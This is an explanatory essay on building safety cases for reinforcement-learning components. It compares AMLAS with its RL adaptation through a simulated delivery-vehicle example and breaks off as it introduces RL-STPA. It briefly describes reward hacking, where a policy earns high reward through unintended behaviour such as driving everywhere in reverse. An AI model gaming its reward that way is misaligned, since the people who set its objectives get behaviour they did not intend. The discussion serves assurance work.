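# Safety cases for reinforcement learning: what has to change from supervised learning

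## What a safety case is, and what supervised-learning assurance takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. The developer writes the case, and an independent assessor or a certification authority looks for flaws in it and decides whether it is convincing.

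Machine learning makes such a case harder to write because a learned component lacks the detailed specification against which an assessor can check conventional software. It has only the data or experience from which it acquired its behaviour. The best-known response is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a six-stage method for building the case alongside the component. The method was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of inputs paired with correct outputs. Parts of it do not fit reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns to maximise a reward by trying actions.

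### A small safety case in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s. The reference for GSN is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal, in a rectangle, states a claim. A strategy, in a parallelogram, describes how smaller claims together support a larger one, and a solution, in a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context elements fix the scope of a claim. An oval marked A holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and an oval marked J holds a justification for a choice. Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones mean "in context of". The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

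For an example, take the simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trained to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle. Part of its case could look like this:

- The top rectangle holds the claim: "The vehicle collides with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions."
- A context element beside it describes the environment: one obstacle, eight unsafe zones and a destination, all in random positions.
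- An oval marked A reads: "The simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings."
- Below the claim, a parallelogram reads: "Argument over ordinary missions and difficult starts."
- Two smaller rectangles follow, one claiming that the limit holds from random starting positions, the other that it holds when the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.
- Under each sits a circle with a test report. In 500 random trials the vehicle collided 5.4% of the time, and in 250 trials from close to the obstacle, 7.6%.

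SCSC states that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true, but the diagram does help a reviewer find specific claims and assumptions to challenge. For example, the 7.6% collision rate comes from 19 collisions in 250 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 12%, so the limit may not hold for the difficult starts. The assumption about the simulator is even easier to challenge once somebody proposes to build the vehicle.

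### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

An RL agent learns by acting and receiving a score, called the reward. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a formula called the reward function computes the agent's reward. For the delivery vehicle, the state includes the positions of the vehicle, the obstacle and the destination, and the action is a pair of wheel speeds. Imrie and colleagues designed the reward function to reward the vehicle for getting closer to the destination and penalise it for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle.

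The policy, usually written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, and a frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change after training. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it. The delivery vehicle's training episodes ended when it reached the destination, hit the obstacle or used up 500 steps.

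An agent that chased only the next reward would never accept a detour. RL therefore maximises the discounted return, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the sum of all rewards from the present step t onwards, with each one shrunk a little for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, determines how much a distant accident weighs in training. Imrie and colleagues set the penalty for a collision at 10 points. A collision 20 steps ahead counts for about 8.2 points when γ is 0.99 and about 1.2 points when γ is 0.9.

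Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. That average can be high even if a few trajectories end in a crash. Imrie and colleagues point out that standard RL does not by itself account for whether the decisions along the way are safe.

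Reinforcement learning tasks are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩: the set of states, the set of actions, the transition function, the reward function and the discount factor. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Whether a real task meets this condition depends partly on what the agent can observe. The delivery vehicle's policy received only 48 range-sensor readings, so it had no information about the vehicle's remaining energy, although running out of energy ended the mission. A safety case that relies on the MDP model has to list such simplifications among its assumptions.

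### The six stages of AMLAS

Supervised learning has a simpler structure. Paterson and colleagues write the training set as pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and assume that an unknown function f produced each y from its x. They define the task as learning a function h that approximates f. In a pedestrian detector, x is a camera frame and y might be a box someone drew around the pedestrian. AMLAS has six stages for assuring such a component.

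1. Scoping. The team takes in the safety requirements for the whole system, which come from an analysis of its hazards, with descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the learned component. It hands on the requirements that fall to the component, in terms that mention no learning technology. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.
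2. Safety requirements. Engineers take that statement and turn it into properties they can measure on a model. The detector shall register any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position, and perform as required across a defined range of lighting. Expert review or simulation then checks that the translation has kept the original intent.
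3. Data management. From the measurable requirements the team derives requirements on the data, under the heads of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It hands on three separate datasets, one for development, one for internal testing and one for verification, and keeps the verification data hidden from the developers.
4. Model learning. Developers train candidate models on the development data, compare them on the internal test data and choose one. They hand on the model, the test results and a log of their design decisions.
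5. Verification. People independent of the developers take the chosen model and try it on the hidden data, or prove properties of it mathematically. They hand on a result for every safety requirement from stage 2.
6. Deployment. Engineers take the model, the system-level requirements and descriptions, and a set of operational scenarios, install the model in the system and test the whole. They hand on the test results and a log of the erroneous outputs that the rest of the system must tolerate.

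Every stage also has a template argument in GSN. The team fills in each template with the evidence from that stage, and the completed arguments together form the safety case for the component.

Although the stages are numbered, Hawkins and colleagues designed the process to return to earlier stages whenever a requirement is not met. In their example, a model's test accuracy is too low and its errors cluster in images with bright sunlight, so the team may need to return to data management and collect more such images. If the model fails verification, the team may have to go back to model learning, data management or even the requirements.

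Hawkins and colleagues focus on off-line supervised learning, in which a component is trained on stored data before it goes into service. They add that RL "may also benefit", particularly from the guidance on safety requirements and data management. This was optimistic about data management, because when Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to RL, they found its three datasets not directly applicable and replaced them with plans for training and testing.

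### What the stages assume

Data management comes before model learning, so the data exist, and hold still, while the team judges them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a classifier for 43 types of road sign under seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a validator can go through the dataset and find which ones are missing. An RL agent has no such dataset to inspect, because it generates its data by acting. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the same loop in robots generally: a robot's actions shape the stream of sensory data from which it has to make its next decision. A vehicle whose early policy keeps veering left will gather little experience of what lies to the right. The reward function matters here too, since it steers the agent's exploration, meaning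 its trying of actions whose results are uncertain. Developers write that function in stage 4, yet it affects the coverage that stage 3 was supposed to settle, an overlap that Imrie and colleagues leave to future work. (Offline RL, which learns from recorded decisions such as hospital records, does start from a fixed dataset, but even there the records do not show which decision was correct.)

Supervised assurance also relies on each input having a correct answer, even if the labels are sometimes wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal-disease model whose errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. Nobody can label one pair of wheel speeds as correct for the delivery vehicle at a given instant, because many routes reach the destination safely and the merit of a turn may only show some steps later. The reward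 can't replace a label, because it scores what the agent did without specifying what it should have done. A policy can also earn a high score through behaviour its designers did not want, which is known as reward hacking.

When each input has a correct answer, an assessor can count errors one input at a time. In another retinal example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model classed urgent referrals as routine 13 times, while a human specialist did so 20 times on the same cases. A safety argument can use this kind of comparison directly. The surrounding system can also correct single errors. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80%, in a car that uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. If a detector were right on 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of three frames would be right about 90% of the time.

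In a control task, errors can accumulate instead. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ends the mission, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. About 63% of missions would then fail, although a per-step error count would show 99% success. The delivery vehicle had energy for 250 steps. To keep collisions to 10% of missions of that length, the chance of a collision at each step would have to stay near 0.04%.

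Real missions will not follow this formula exactly. Many mistakes are recoverable, so 63% is too pessimistic. But one poor action can also put the agent in states it rarely encountered in training, where the next mistake is more likely. In both cases the error rate per step is a poor predictor of the risk per mission, so Imrie and colleagues argue that safety should be analysed over sequences of steps, because it is hard to say what "safe" means for a single state and action.

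The last assumption is that training harms no one. If a classifier mistakes a pedestrian in a stored picture for a lamp post during training, the only consequence is an adjustment to its parameters. (Collecting the pictures can be dangerous, and Hawkins and colleagues allow simulated or altered data for that reason.) An RL agent finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and on a road or at a bedside that action may harm other people. Developers of physical systems therefore usually train in a simulator first. This removes most of the immediate danger, but the safety case then needs evidence that behaviour in the simulator carries over to the real world.

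Non-stationarity, or change over time, complicates all of this, and the word has three senses that are easy to confuse.

- The training data change while the agent learns, because each new version of the policy visits different states. This happens in any project where the agent learns by interaction, even if the developers later freeze the policy and nothing outside ever changes.
- The environment changes after approval, as when a road acquires a new layout or a hospital begins to admit a different mix of patients. A frozen policy and a supervised classifier are equally exposed, and AMLAS responds by requiring monitors on key assumptions, such as a light sensor that prompts the car to return control to the driver after dark.
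- The policy itself changes after approval, either because it goes on learning in service or because its developers install a retrained version. Hawkins and colleagues cover the retrained version by requiring the deployment stage again for every update, which is hard to apply to a policy that alters itself from one hour to the next.

Engineers disagree about how to build a safety case under these conditions. Some would extend the AMLAS process, keeping its six stages and rewriting those that assume a dataset. Others would analyse the trained policy, starting from the hazards its behaviour could cause. A third group would base the case on a separate safety layer that checks each action and overrides unsafe ones. After approval, engineers can either freeze the policy or let it change and update the safety case to match.

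## The view that the supervised-learning process can be extended

Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL in July 2025. It keeps the six stages of AMLAS in their original order and changes the parts that assume a labelled dataset. The authors all worked at York, and one, Richard Hawkins, was also the first author of the original AMLAS guidance.

### The case for keeping the six stages

Most of what AMLAS requires does not depend on labels. With any learning method, a team has to identify the hazards, decide which safety requirements apply to the learned component, arrange independent tests and check that the component works inside the larger system. A team that abandoned AMLAS because of its dataset requirements would have to reinvent all of this. Extending AMLAS would also help assessors, because a car with a supervised pedestrian detector and an RL controller could have one safety case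 in a single format. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the web page through which York distributes the method, organisations from healthcare to transport have made AMLAS part of their safety processes, and new standards refer to it. This is the developers' own account, but even modest adoption means that some assessors already know what an AMLAS argument should contain.

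Under AMLAS-RL, the team sets the requirements before anyone trains a policy, and independent testers prepare checks that the developers do not see. Without this order, an RL developer can easily write a reward function, train a policy, watch what it does and then set requirements that it happens to meet. Imrie and colleagues also expect the order to save effort, because a team that trains a policy first could find afterwards that the requirements were inadequate, the agent was not capable of the task or the operating domain was too broad.

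Better algorithms would not remove the need for such a process. Safe-RL methods build safety constraints into the learning itself and produce a policy, perhaps with a mathematical guarantee that holds under certain assumptions. Somebody still has to show that the constraint corresponds to a real hazard and that the assumptions hold where the system will operate. In AMLAS-RL, a team can use these methods within a stage. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* (2025), published a few months before AMLAS-RL, introduced the SAFE-RL framework, which also starts from the difficulty of building safety cases for RL components, and demonstrated it on three applications in small autonomous vehicles. The published results for AMLAS-RL cover only one simulated vehicle, so the case for it rests more on the original method's record than on its own trials.

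York has a more practical project behind the adaptation. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025), in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, describe a robotic arm that would work inside contaminated gloveboxes, sealed cabinets where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The team trained the arm's RL controller in a simulator and built a physical version of the workspace with an industrial arm, a two-finger gripper, two 3D cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets". Its hazard analysis led to requirements such as placing objects correctly and keeping the glovebox intact. Imrie and Stefanakos report no test results for the arm, so the only numerical results for AMLAS-RL come from the delivery vehicle.

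### Scoping and requirements

Stage 1 is the same as in AMLAS, which assumes the system-level requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the safety case for the whole system.

For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues set a minimum success rate of 60%. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step, whatever it does. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers ask how each function of a system could deviate from its intended behaviour, finds that about 20 steps in unsafe zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. Operators can recover a vehicle that breaks down, but recovering a damaged one puts them in danger. The team therefore writes three requirements:

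- The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

One crash in ten deliveries would be too many in most real settings, so these limits are best taken as an illustration.

Stage 2 changes more. In a supervised project, engineers translate the allocated requirements into measurable properties of a model, such as a tolerance in pixels. An RL policy can cause a hazard more directly because its output is the system's action. Imrie and colleagues judge safety over sequences of steps, so they expect the component's requirements to overlap with those for the whole system. How far they overlap depends on how much the policy controls. A policy that only steers a car shares control with whatever operates the brakes, so some translation is still needed. The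 delivery vehicle's policy controls both wheels, and the three requirements pass through stage 2 unchanged.

This removes a common source of error, because nobody has to translate the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they write for it. The drawback is that the component becomes as slow to test as the system. A detector can work through a thousand stored images quickly, but testing the vehicle a thousand times requires a thousand complete missions.

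In stage 2, the team also looks for requirements that conflict with the main objective. The shortest route may run through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle, so the team flags the zone and collision requirements for the developers. The developers can then subtract a penalty from the reward, or treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. The team doesn't need to flag the success requirement, because the reward already favours reaching the destination.

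The example does not cover robustness. In the original method, Hawkins and colleagues require every set of machine-learning safety requirements to cover it as well as performance. They call a model robust if it still performs well when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for instance on a flooded road or after a sensor failure. None of the vehicle's three requirements concerns a noisy or broken range sensor, and no later trial includes one. In a supervised project, an engineer would probably notice this while translating the requirements. A team that uses the requirements without translating them needs some other reminder to consider robustness.

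### From datasets to plans

Imrie and colleagues make most of their changes to AMLAS in stage 3, data management. They keep the four properties required of data and reinterpret them for a simulator that generates the agent's experience.

| Property | For a labelled dataset | For an RL simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images come from the same camera model as the deployed system uses | The simulated sensor inputs mirror those of the deployed system |
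| Accuracy | At least three experts check each image of a skin lesion | The simulator reproduces real-world dynamics |
| Balance | A weather dataset has a similar number of samples from every month | Training encourages exploration and returns to states where appropriate |
| Completeness | A security camera's dataset includes day and night | The simulator covers the operating environment |

Accuracy changes the most. A wrong label affects one image, and another expert may catch it, but if a simulator has the wrong friction between wheel and floor, every training step contains the same error, and more training will not dilute it.

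Balance is the hardest of the four to settle in advance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Anyone with the patient records could have found this imbalance before training. The equivalent for the delivery vehicle would be too little experience close to the obstacle, which nobody can check for until training has begun.

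In the original guidance, Hawkins and colleagues already allow simulators where real samples are impossible to gather. They ask for a record of the simulators' configuration and add that simulators might need their own approval process, comparable to the qualification of software tools in aviation. Simulation is normal practice in RL, rather than the fallback it was for supervised learning. For the glovebox arm, Imrie and Stefanakos say that the evidence about the simulator will include the accuracy of the physics engine and the similarity between the simulated and physical workspaces.

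The delivery-vehicle example does not require such evidence. Imrie and colleagues state that Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe-RL research, can capture the vehicle and its environment perfectly. This is true only because the example has no physical vehicle. The example therefore omits the most difficult evidence in the new stage 3.

With no datasets to pass on, the team produces three plans. The training plan describes how the agent will learn, including the simulator, the rules for ending an episode and the measurements that show whether learning is succeeding. For the vehicle, the plan calls for placing all objects uniformly at random and starting with 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each, or at most 250,000 steps of experience. For every episode, the developers record the total reward, whether and how quickly the vehicle reached its destination, any collision and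 the time in unsafe zones. They then decide whether the policy is ready to test, needs more training or needs a new implementation.

The limit of 500 steps is twice what the vehicle's energy allows. Imrie and colleagues reasonably chose it to support exploration, but it means the energy limit plays no part in training. An episode in which the vehicle arrives after 400 steps therefore counts as a success in training, even though it fails the first requirement.

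The internal test plan consists of 1,000 trials with random placements. Each trial ends when the vehicle arrives, collides or runs out of energy, and the developers compare the average results with the requirements. An independent team writes the verification plan to find out whether and when the policy fails. This plan specifies 500 random trials, 250 trials that start close to the obstacle, and a formal model built from 5,000 further trials. The developers have no access to it while they work.

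Hiding the verification plan from the developers gives less protection than hiding a verification dataset. In supervised learning, developers who saw the verification images could tune the model to them. The 500 random trials use the same distribution of placements as training and internal testing, so knowing about them would hardly help the developers. Knowing about the starts near the obstacle would help, because the developers could add such starts to the training plan. The protection therefore depends on how many situations of this kind the verification team can think of.

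The original method also includes validating the finished datasets against the data requirements. Imrie and colleagues describe no corresponding check of the states the agent visited in training. Uniform placement varies how episodes begin, but the agent could still spend most of its 250,000 steps in a small fraction of the possible situations.

### Training the vehicle

Stage 4, model learning, keeps its structure. The main addition is that the development log must include the reward function and any cost function, along with the usual details of architecture and software libraries. An assessor can then see what training optimised. If the policy exploits the reward function, the team can also use the log to help work out whether the developers encoded a good requirement badly or the requirement itself lacked detail.

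Candidate policies may have different reward functions, and a more generous function can always make a policy look better. Their reward totals are therefore useless for comparison. Imrie and colleagues instead compare candidates by how well they satisfy the safety requirements in the internal tests. They use the reward total only as a sign of whether the agent is learning.

For the vehicle, the developers chose an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks together. One, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, training moves this estimate towards

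r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what follows. The other network, the actor, is the policy itself. It takes the 48 range readings and outputs two wheel speeds, and training shifts its parameters towards actions that the critic rates more highly. After training, the vehicle needs only the actor.

The developers justify DDPG by saying that it suits continuous states and actions. An assessor could ask for a fuller justification, because TD3 and SAC also handle continuous actions. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page for a safe-RL software library, lists DDPG with a conference date of 2016 and the other two with 2018. It also lists a constrained version of DDPG that adjusts the weight of safety costs during training. The developers had flagged two requirements as conflicting with the objective, so they ought to explain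 in the log why they preferred a fixed penalty in the reward to the constrained version.

The internal tests gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Missions that reached the destination with energy left | 60.2% |
| Average energy left after a successful mission | 161 |
| Average time in unsafe zones per mission | 15.94 steps |
| Missions that ended in a collision | 7.56% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy satisfies its requirements and pass it to the verification team. The success rate exceeds the required minimum by two missions in 1,000. The time in unsafe zones is an average, so it gives little indication of whether individual missions exceeded 20 steps.

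A trial can end only in arrival, collision or an empty battery, so the table implies that about 32% of the vehicles ran out of energy. Successful missions used 89 units on average, and the stranded vehicles had 250, so most of them probably got stuck or drove in circles rather than starting with too little energy. The three requirements permit this, since a stranded vehicle only counts against the 60% success rate. Still, the developers would want to know why about a third of missions fail this way before they handed the policy on.

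### Verification, and the return to stage 3

Stage 5 stays close to the original, apart from the hidden plan. Imrie and colleagues stress that verification has to go beyond the reward function and use measures that fit the particular problem, especially in situations that could be unsafe or could expose reward hacking. Their verification team obtained these results:

| Measure | Limit | 500 random trials | 250 trials from near the obstacle | Model checking |
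|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination with energy left | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The last column comes from a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each one to every other. The chain includes no choice of actions because the policy has already fixed them. To keep the chain small, the team describes each moment by four quantities: the status of the journey, the remaining energy, the distance to the obstacle and the distance to an unsafe zone. It estimates the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials. It writes the requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements such as "the probability of eventually colliding is at most 0.1", and uses the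 model checker PRISM to evaluate them on the chain.

Most of the agreement between model checking and the random trials follows from how the team built the chain, so it provides little independent confirmation. Energy falls by one at every step, so each energy level corresponds to one moment in the mission. If the team took the transition probabilities straight from the trials, the chain reproduces the share of vehicles in each state at each moment. In that case, counting the successes among the 5,000 trials would have given about the same 60.4% success rate.

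A formal model is more useful for questions that simple counting can't easily answer, such as how likely a collision is once the vehicle is 0.3 metres from the obstacle with 100 units of energy left. The simplification matters a great deal here because the chain doesn't record the vehicle's direction, so a vehicle driving towards the obstacle and one driving away from it can be in the same state. Imrie and colleagues recommend checking whether the abstraction still captures the important elements of the system. They also think building the model is worthwhile even if it produces no usable proof, because it makes the team explore the problem.

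The trials from near the obstacle are the most informative part of the table. Collisions stay under the limit, but the success rate falls below 60%, and the average time in unsafe zones rises by about half, to 23.48 steps. The shortfall in successes is only six missions out of 250, which could easily be chance, but the longer time in unsafe zones is harder to attribute to chance. Imrie and colleagues don't explain it. The policy may be getting away from the obstacle by driving through the zones, since the reward function penalises a step in a zone only a hundredth as much as a collision.

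They advise the team to return to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans, for the same reason as with the image model that failed in bright sunlight. The training plan may have started the agent near the obstacle too rarely. The ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle covers about 0.16 square metres, while the eight unsafe zones cover about one square metre if they do not overlap, so random placement will seldom put the vehicle in the ring. The internal test plan had the same weakness, so the developers' own 1,000 trials did not reveal the problem.

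Whether the vehicle has failed depends on how one reads the requirements. They set limits for missions in general, and the environment description puts every object in a random position. If difficult starts are therefore counted together with all the others, the vehicle passes with 60.8%. Imrie and colleagues hold that the limits should also apply to the difficult starts alone, so they treat the vehicle as having failed stage 5. This stricter reading is safer, but the team should choose it in stage 2, because once it has seen the results it can pick whichever reading gives the answer it wants.

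Going back also makes the original test less informative. Once the developers know why the policy failed, they can train for starts near the obstacle, and repeating the test will show only that they did so. New tests are easier to create in RL, where a simulator can generate difficult situations, than in supervised learning, where the project has to collect and label a new verification set. Revising the verification plan at the same time, as Imrie and colleagues advise, should therefore include finding scenarios that the developers have not heard about.

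### The swapped labels

The formal part of the example contains what appears to be a slip. Imrie and colleagues give the status of the journey, m, four possible values. It is 0 when the vehicle is travelling outside the unsafe zones, 1 when it is inside one, 2 when it has hit the obstacle and 3 when it has reached the destination. They then express two of the requirements as follows:

- C1: P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6
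- C2: P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

They describe C1 as the success requirement and C2 as the collision requirement. But as they define them, C1 requires a collision on at least 60% of missions, and C2 allows the vehicle to arrive on at most 10%. The numbers for collision and arrival seem to be swapped.

The error probably did not affect the results. Model checking gave 60.4% for success and 5.8% for collisions, close to the results of the ordinary trials. If the program had evaluated the formulas as printed, the vehicle would have failed on both by a wide margin. The formulas also look like shorthand for what the team ran, because they lack the operator F, meaning "eventually". A third formula, for time in unsafe zones, counts steps until m = 2. Under the usual rules, its value is infinite if the vehicle may never reach that state, but the table gives 17.52. The team must have computed that figure another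 way, which only its property file could show.

A model checker establishes whether a formula is true of a model. Whether the formula expresses the requirement is a matter for human reviewers, who have to trace every symbol back to its definition. PRISM's manual calls identifying the right set of states one of the most fundamental tasks in specifying a property. Descriptive names make this much easier to check than bare numbers do, and PRISM's published examples include labels such as "crash" and "robot_goal". Written in that style, the two requirements would be:

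- P>=0.6 [ F "arrived" ]
- P<=0.1 [ F "collided" ]

Anyone who had swapped these labels would probably notice on a first reading.

Reviewers should also ask for the computed probabilities, not just the verdicts. In this example, reviewers can tell from the percentages that the slip is probably confined to the printed text, which they couldn't tell from a report that just marked C1 and C2 as satisfied. Some errors are harder to spot because they make a property easier to satisfy. If an engineer typed m = 4, a status that never occurs, in the collision formula, the computed probability would be zero and the vehicle would pass however often it crashed. A useful test is to run the same formula on a policy known to crash and check that the policy fails.

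The paper has other small errors that a reviewer of a real safety case would send back. The collision requirement, as worded, could mean that the vehicle avoids the obstacle with a probability of only 0.1. The eight unsafe zones are numbered from 0 to 8, which would make nine. A collision rate of 7.56% is impossible in exactly 1,000 trials. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so taken literally it rewards the vehicle for crashing. These errors have little bearing on the merits of AMLAS-RL as a process, but they suggest that a check is missing, because in the example the verification team writes the formal properties and nobody outside that team reviews them. AMLAS already has domain experts validate the safety requirements in stage 2, and the same people could compare the formal properties with the requirements in stage 5.

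### Deployment

The vehicle failed stage 5, so Imrie and colleagues describe how stage 6 would proceed once an improved policy had passed. The tests follow the original method. The vehicle's operational scenarios include the tasks before and after the drive, because the mission is to deliver goods in good condition.

Imrie and colleagues want the log of erroneous behaviour for an RL policy to record sequences of states, whereas an entry for a classifier can consist of one input and one wrong output. Recording sequences may require analysis over longer periods, and it could reveal behaviour that looks harmless at any single step. They imagine a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which might earn a high reward and still endanger its goods, depending on how it carries them.

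Their suggestion for using the log is less convincing. After a crash, the team would look for the state and action just before it, and might then add a shield, a mechanism that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. This fits poorly with their argument in stage 2 that safety depends on sequences of steps. If a vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast, the last action before the impact may be as good as any other available, and the mistake that caused the crash may have come ten steps earlier. The log would contain those steps, so the team could look further back.

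*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development. The same criticism applies to AMLAS-RL, whose main outputs after integration are test results and a log, and whose worked example ends before the vehicle enters service. The paper also objects that AMLAS has limited tooling for managing evidence and generating safety cases. York does offer a Microsoft Visio tool that assembles the safety case as the team completes each activity, but it is a prototype from May 2022.

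### When the reward changes the data

Imrie and colleagues leave the overlap between stages 3 and 4 unresolved. It appears in their description of the training plan, which they expect to include the reward function even though the design of that function belongs to the next stage.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers respond to the poor results near the obstacle by increasing the penalty for a collision. The new policy may learn early in training to keep well away from the obstacle, and will then gather less experience close to it. The training plan has not changed, and the simulator is as accurate and complete as before, but the balance of the data is worse where the policy was weak. When the next verification team starts the vehicle 0.2 metres from the obstacle, the new policy may do no better than the old one, or even worse.

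Other decisions in stage 4 have a similar effect. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the policy's actions, so the amount of noise also affects where the vehicle goes. The developers may also train several candidates with different reward functions. Each candidate then learns from different experience, so a single argument about the data, written in stage 3, can't cover all of them.

Iteration only partly helps. AMLAS-RL allows the team to return to stage 3 after any change to the reward, but before training the team can still examine only the simulator, the starting positions and the rules for ending episodes. One solution would be to split the argument about data in two. In stage 3, the team would argue that the simulator and the training plan make all the relevant situations reachable. After training, it would measure which states the chosen candidate had visited, and argue from those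 measurements that the agent had enough experience of each dangerous situation. Any change to the reward function would require new measurements. The team could model this second step on the original method's validation of datasets, and the training records would already contain most of the necessary data if the developers saved the trajectories.

Imrie and colleagues plan to investigate the overlap by turning the vehicle example into a full demonstrator. The task would stay the same, but the policy would be trained in a simulator such as Gazebo and then run on a physical robot such as the Husky, a wheeled research platform. The team would have to show that the simulator is accurate enough for its results to carry over to the robot, which the published example does not do. It could compare success rates, collisions and time in unsafe zones between simulation and reality, and check whether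 a policy that passes stage 5 in Gazebo still passes in a laboratory.

The verification plan would have to change as well. At the published rates, 500 random trials on a physical robot would produce 27 collisions and leave the robot stranded 169 times, and the 5,000 trials behind the formal model would add about 290 collisions. A team with one robot can't do this, so it would have to get most of its evidence from simulation and use a few physical trials to check the simulator.

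In August 2026, more than a year after the paper, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page for AMLAS still listed no RL version. One of the worked cases on the page is the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment. It learned by offline RL from hospital records, so the team had a fixed dataset to examine. A robot that gathers its own experience is a harder test, and York has not yet published results from one.

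## The view that assurance should start from the hazards of a trained policy

The team in the AMLAS-RL example could hardly have predicted, before the policy existed, that it would leave about a third of the delivery vehicles stranded. On a rival view of assurance, engineers can't write down in advance how a learned policy will fail, so they should train it, search for unsafe behaviour and use the findings to train a better one. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established hazard analysis.

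### Why train first

Engineers can divide a conventional autopilot into modules for perception, path planning and motor control, and ask how each might fail. An RL policy maps sensor readings to commands in one learned step, so it has no separate path planner to test. It may also behave badly in states it never reached in training.

Senczyszyn and colleagues find the usual remedies insufficient. Constrained training needs a safety specification in advance, and a shield works poorly on behaviour its designers did not anticipate. Formal verification of the neural network usually requires a simplified policy and scales badly.

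This argument applies more to the causes of hazards than to the hazards themselves. Before training, a team can predict that a drone might hit a tree, but not that a particular policy will steer too gently around the tree in a 9 m/s wind. The team can therefore still list the hazards before training, and RL-STPA begins with such a list.

### STPA in five steps

Nancy Leveson developed STPA on the premise that accidents result from inadequate control of a system, which can happen even when no component has broken. This suits RL well. A policy that flies into a tree has usually not malfunctioned, because it is doing what it learned to do. The doors of a train make a simple example of the ordinary method:

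1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injured passenger, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as doors standing open while the train moves.
2. Model the control structure. A diagram shows the door controller, the motors it commands and the sensors that report the train's speed and the position of the doors.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. The team asks when each command would be dangerous. Opening the doors on a moving train is unsafe, and so is keeping them shut during a fire.
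4. Identify loss scenarios. These explain why the controller might do such a thing. For example, the speed sensor may read zero because the wheels have locked on an icy rail.
5. Derive safety requirements. The controller might have to confirm from a second sensor that the train has stopped.

Step 4 requires engineers to follow the controller's logic. They can't do this with a neural network, so Senczyszyn and colleagues replace much of the reasoning with experiments.

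### How RL-STPA changes the method

Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to carry a package through a forest. It must stay below 15 m/s, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The team lists three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

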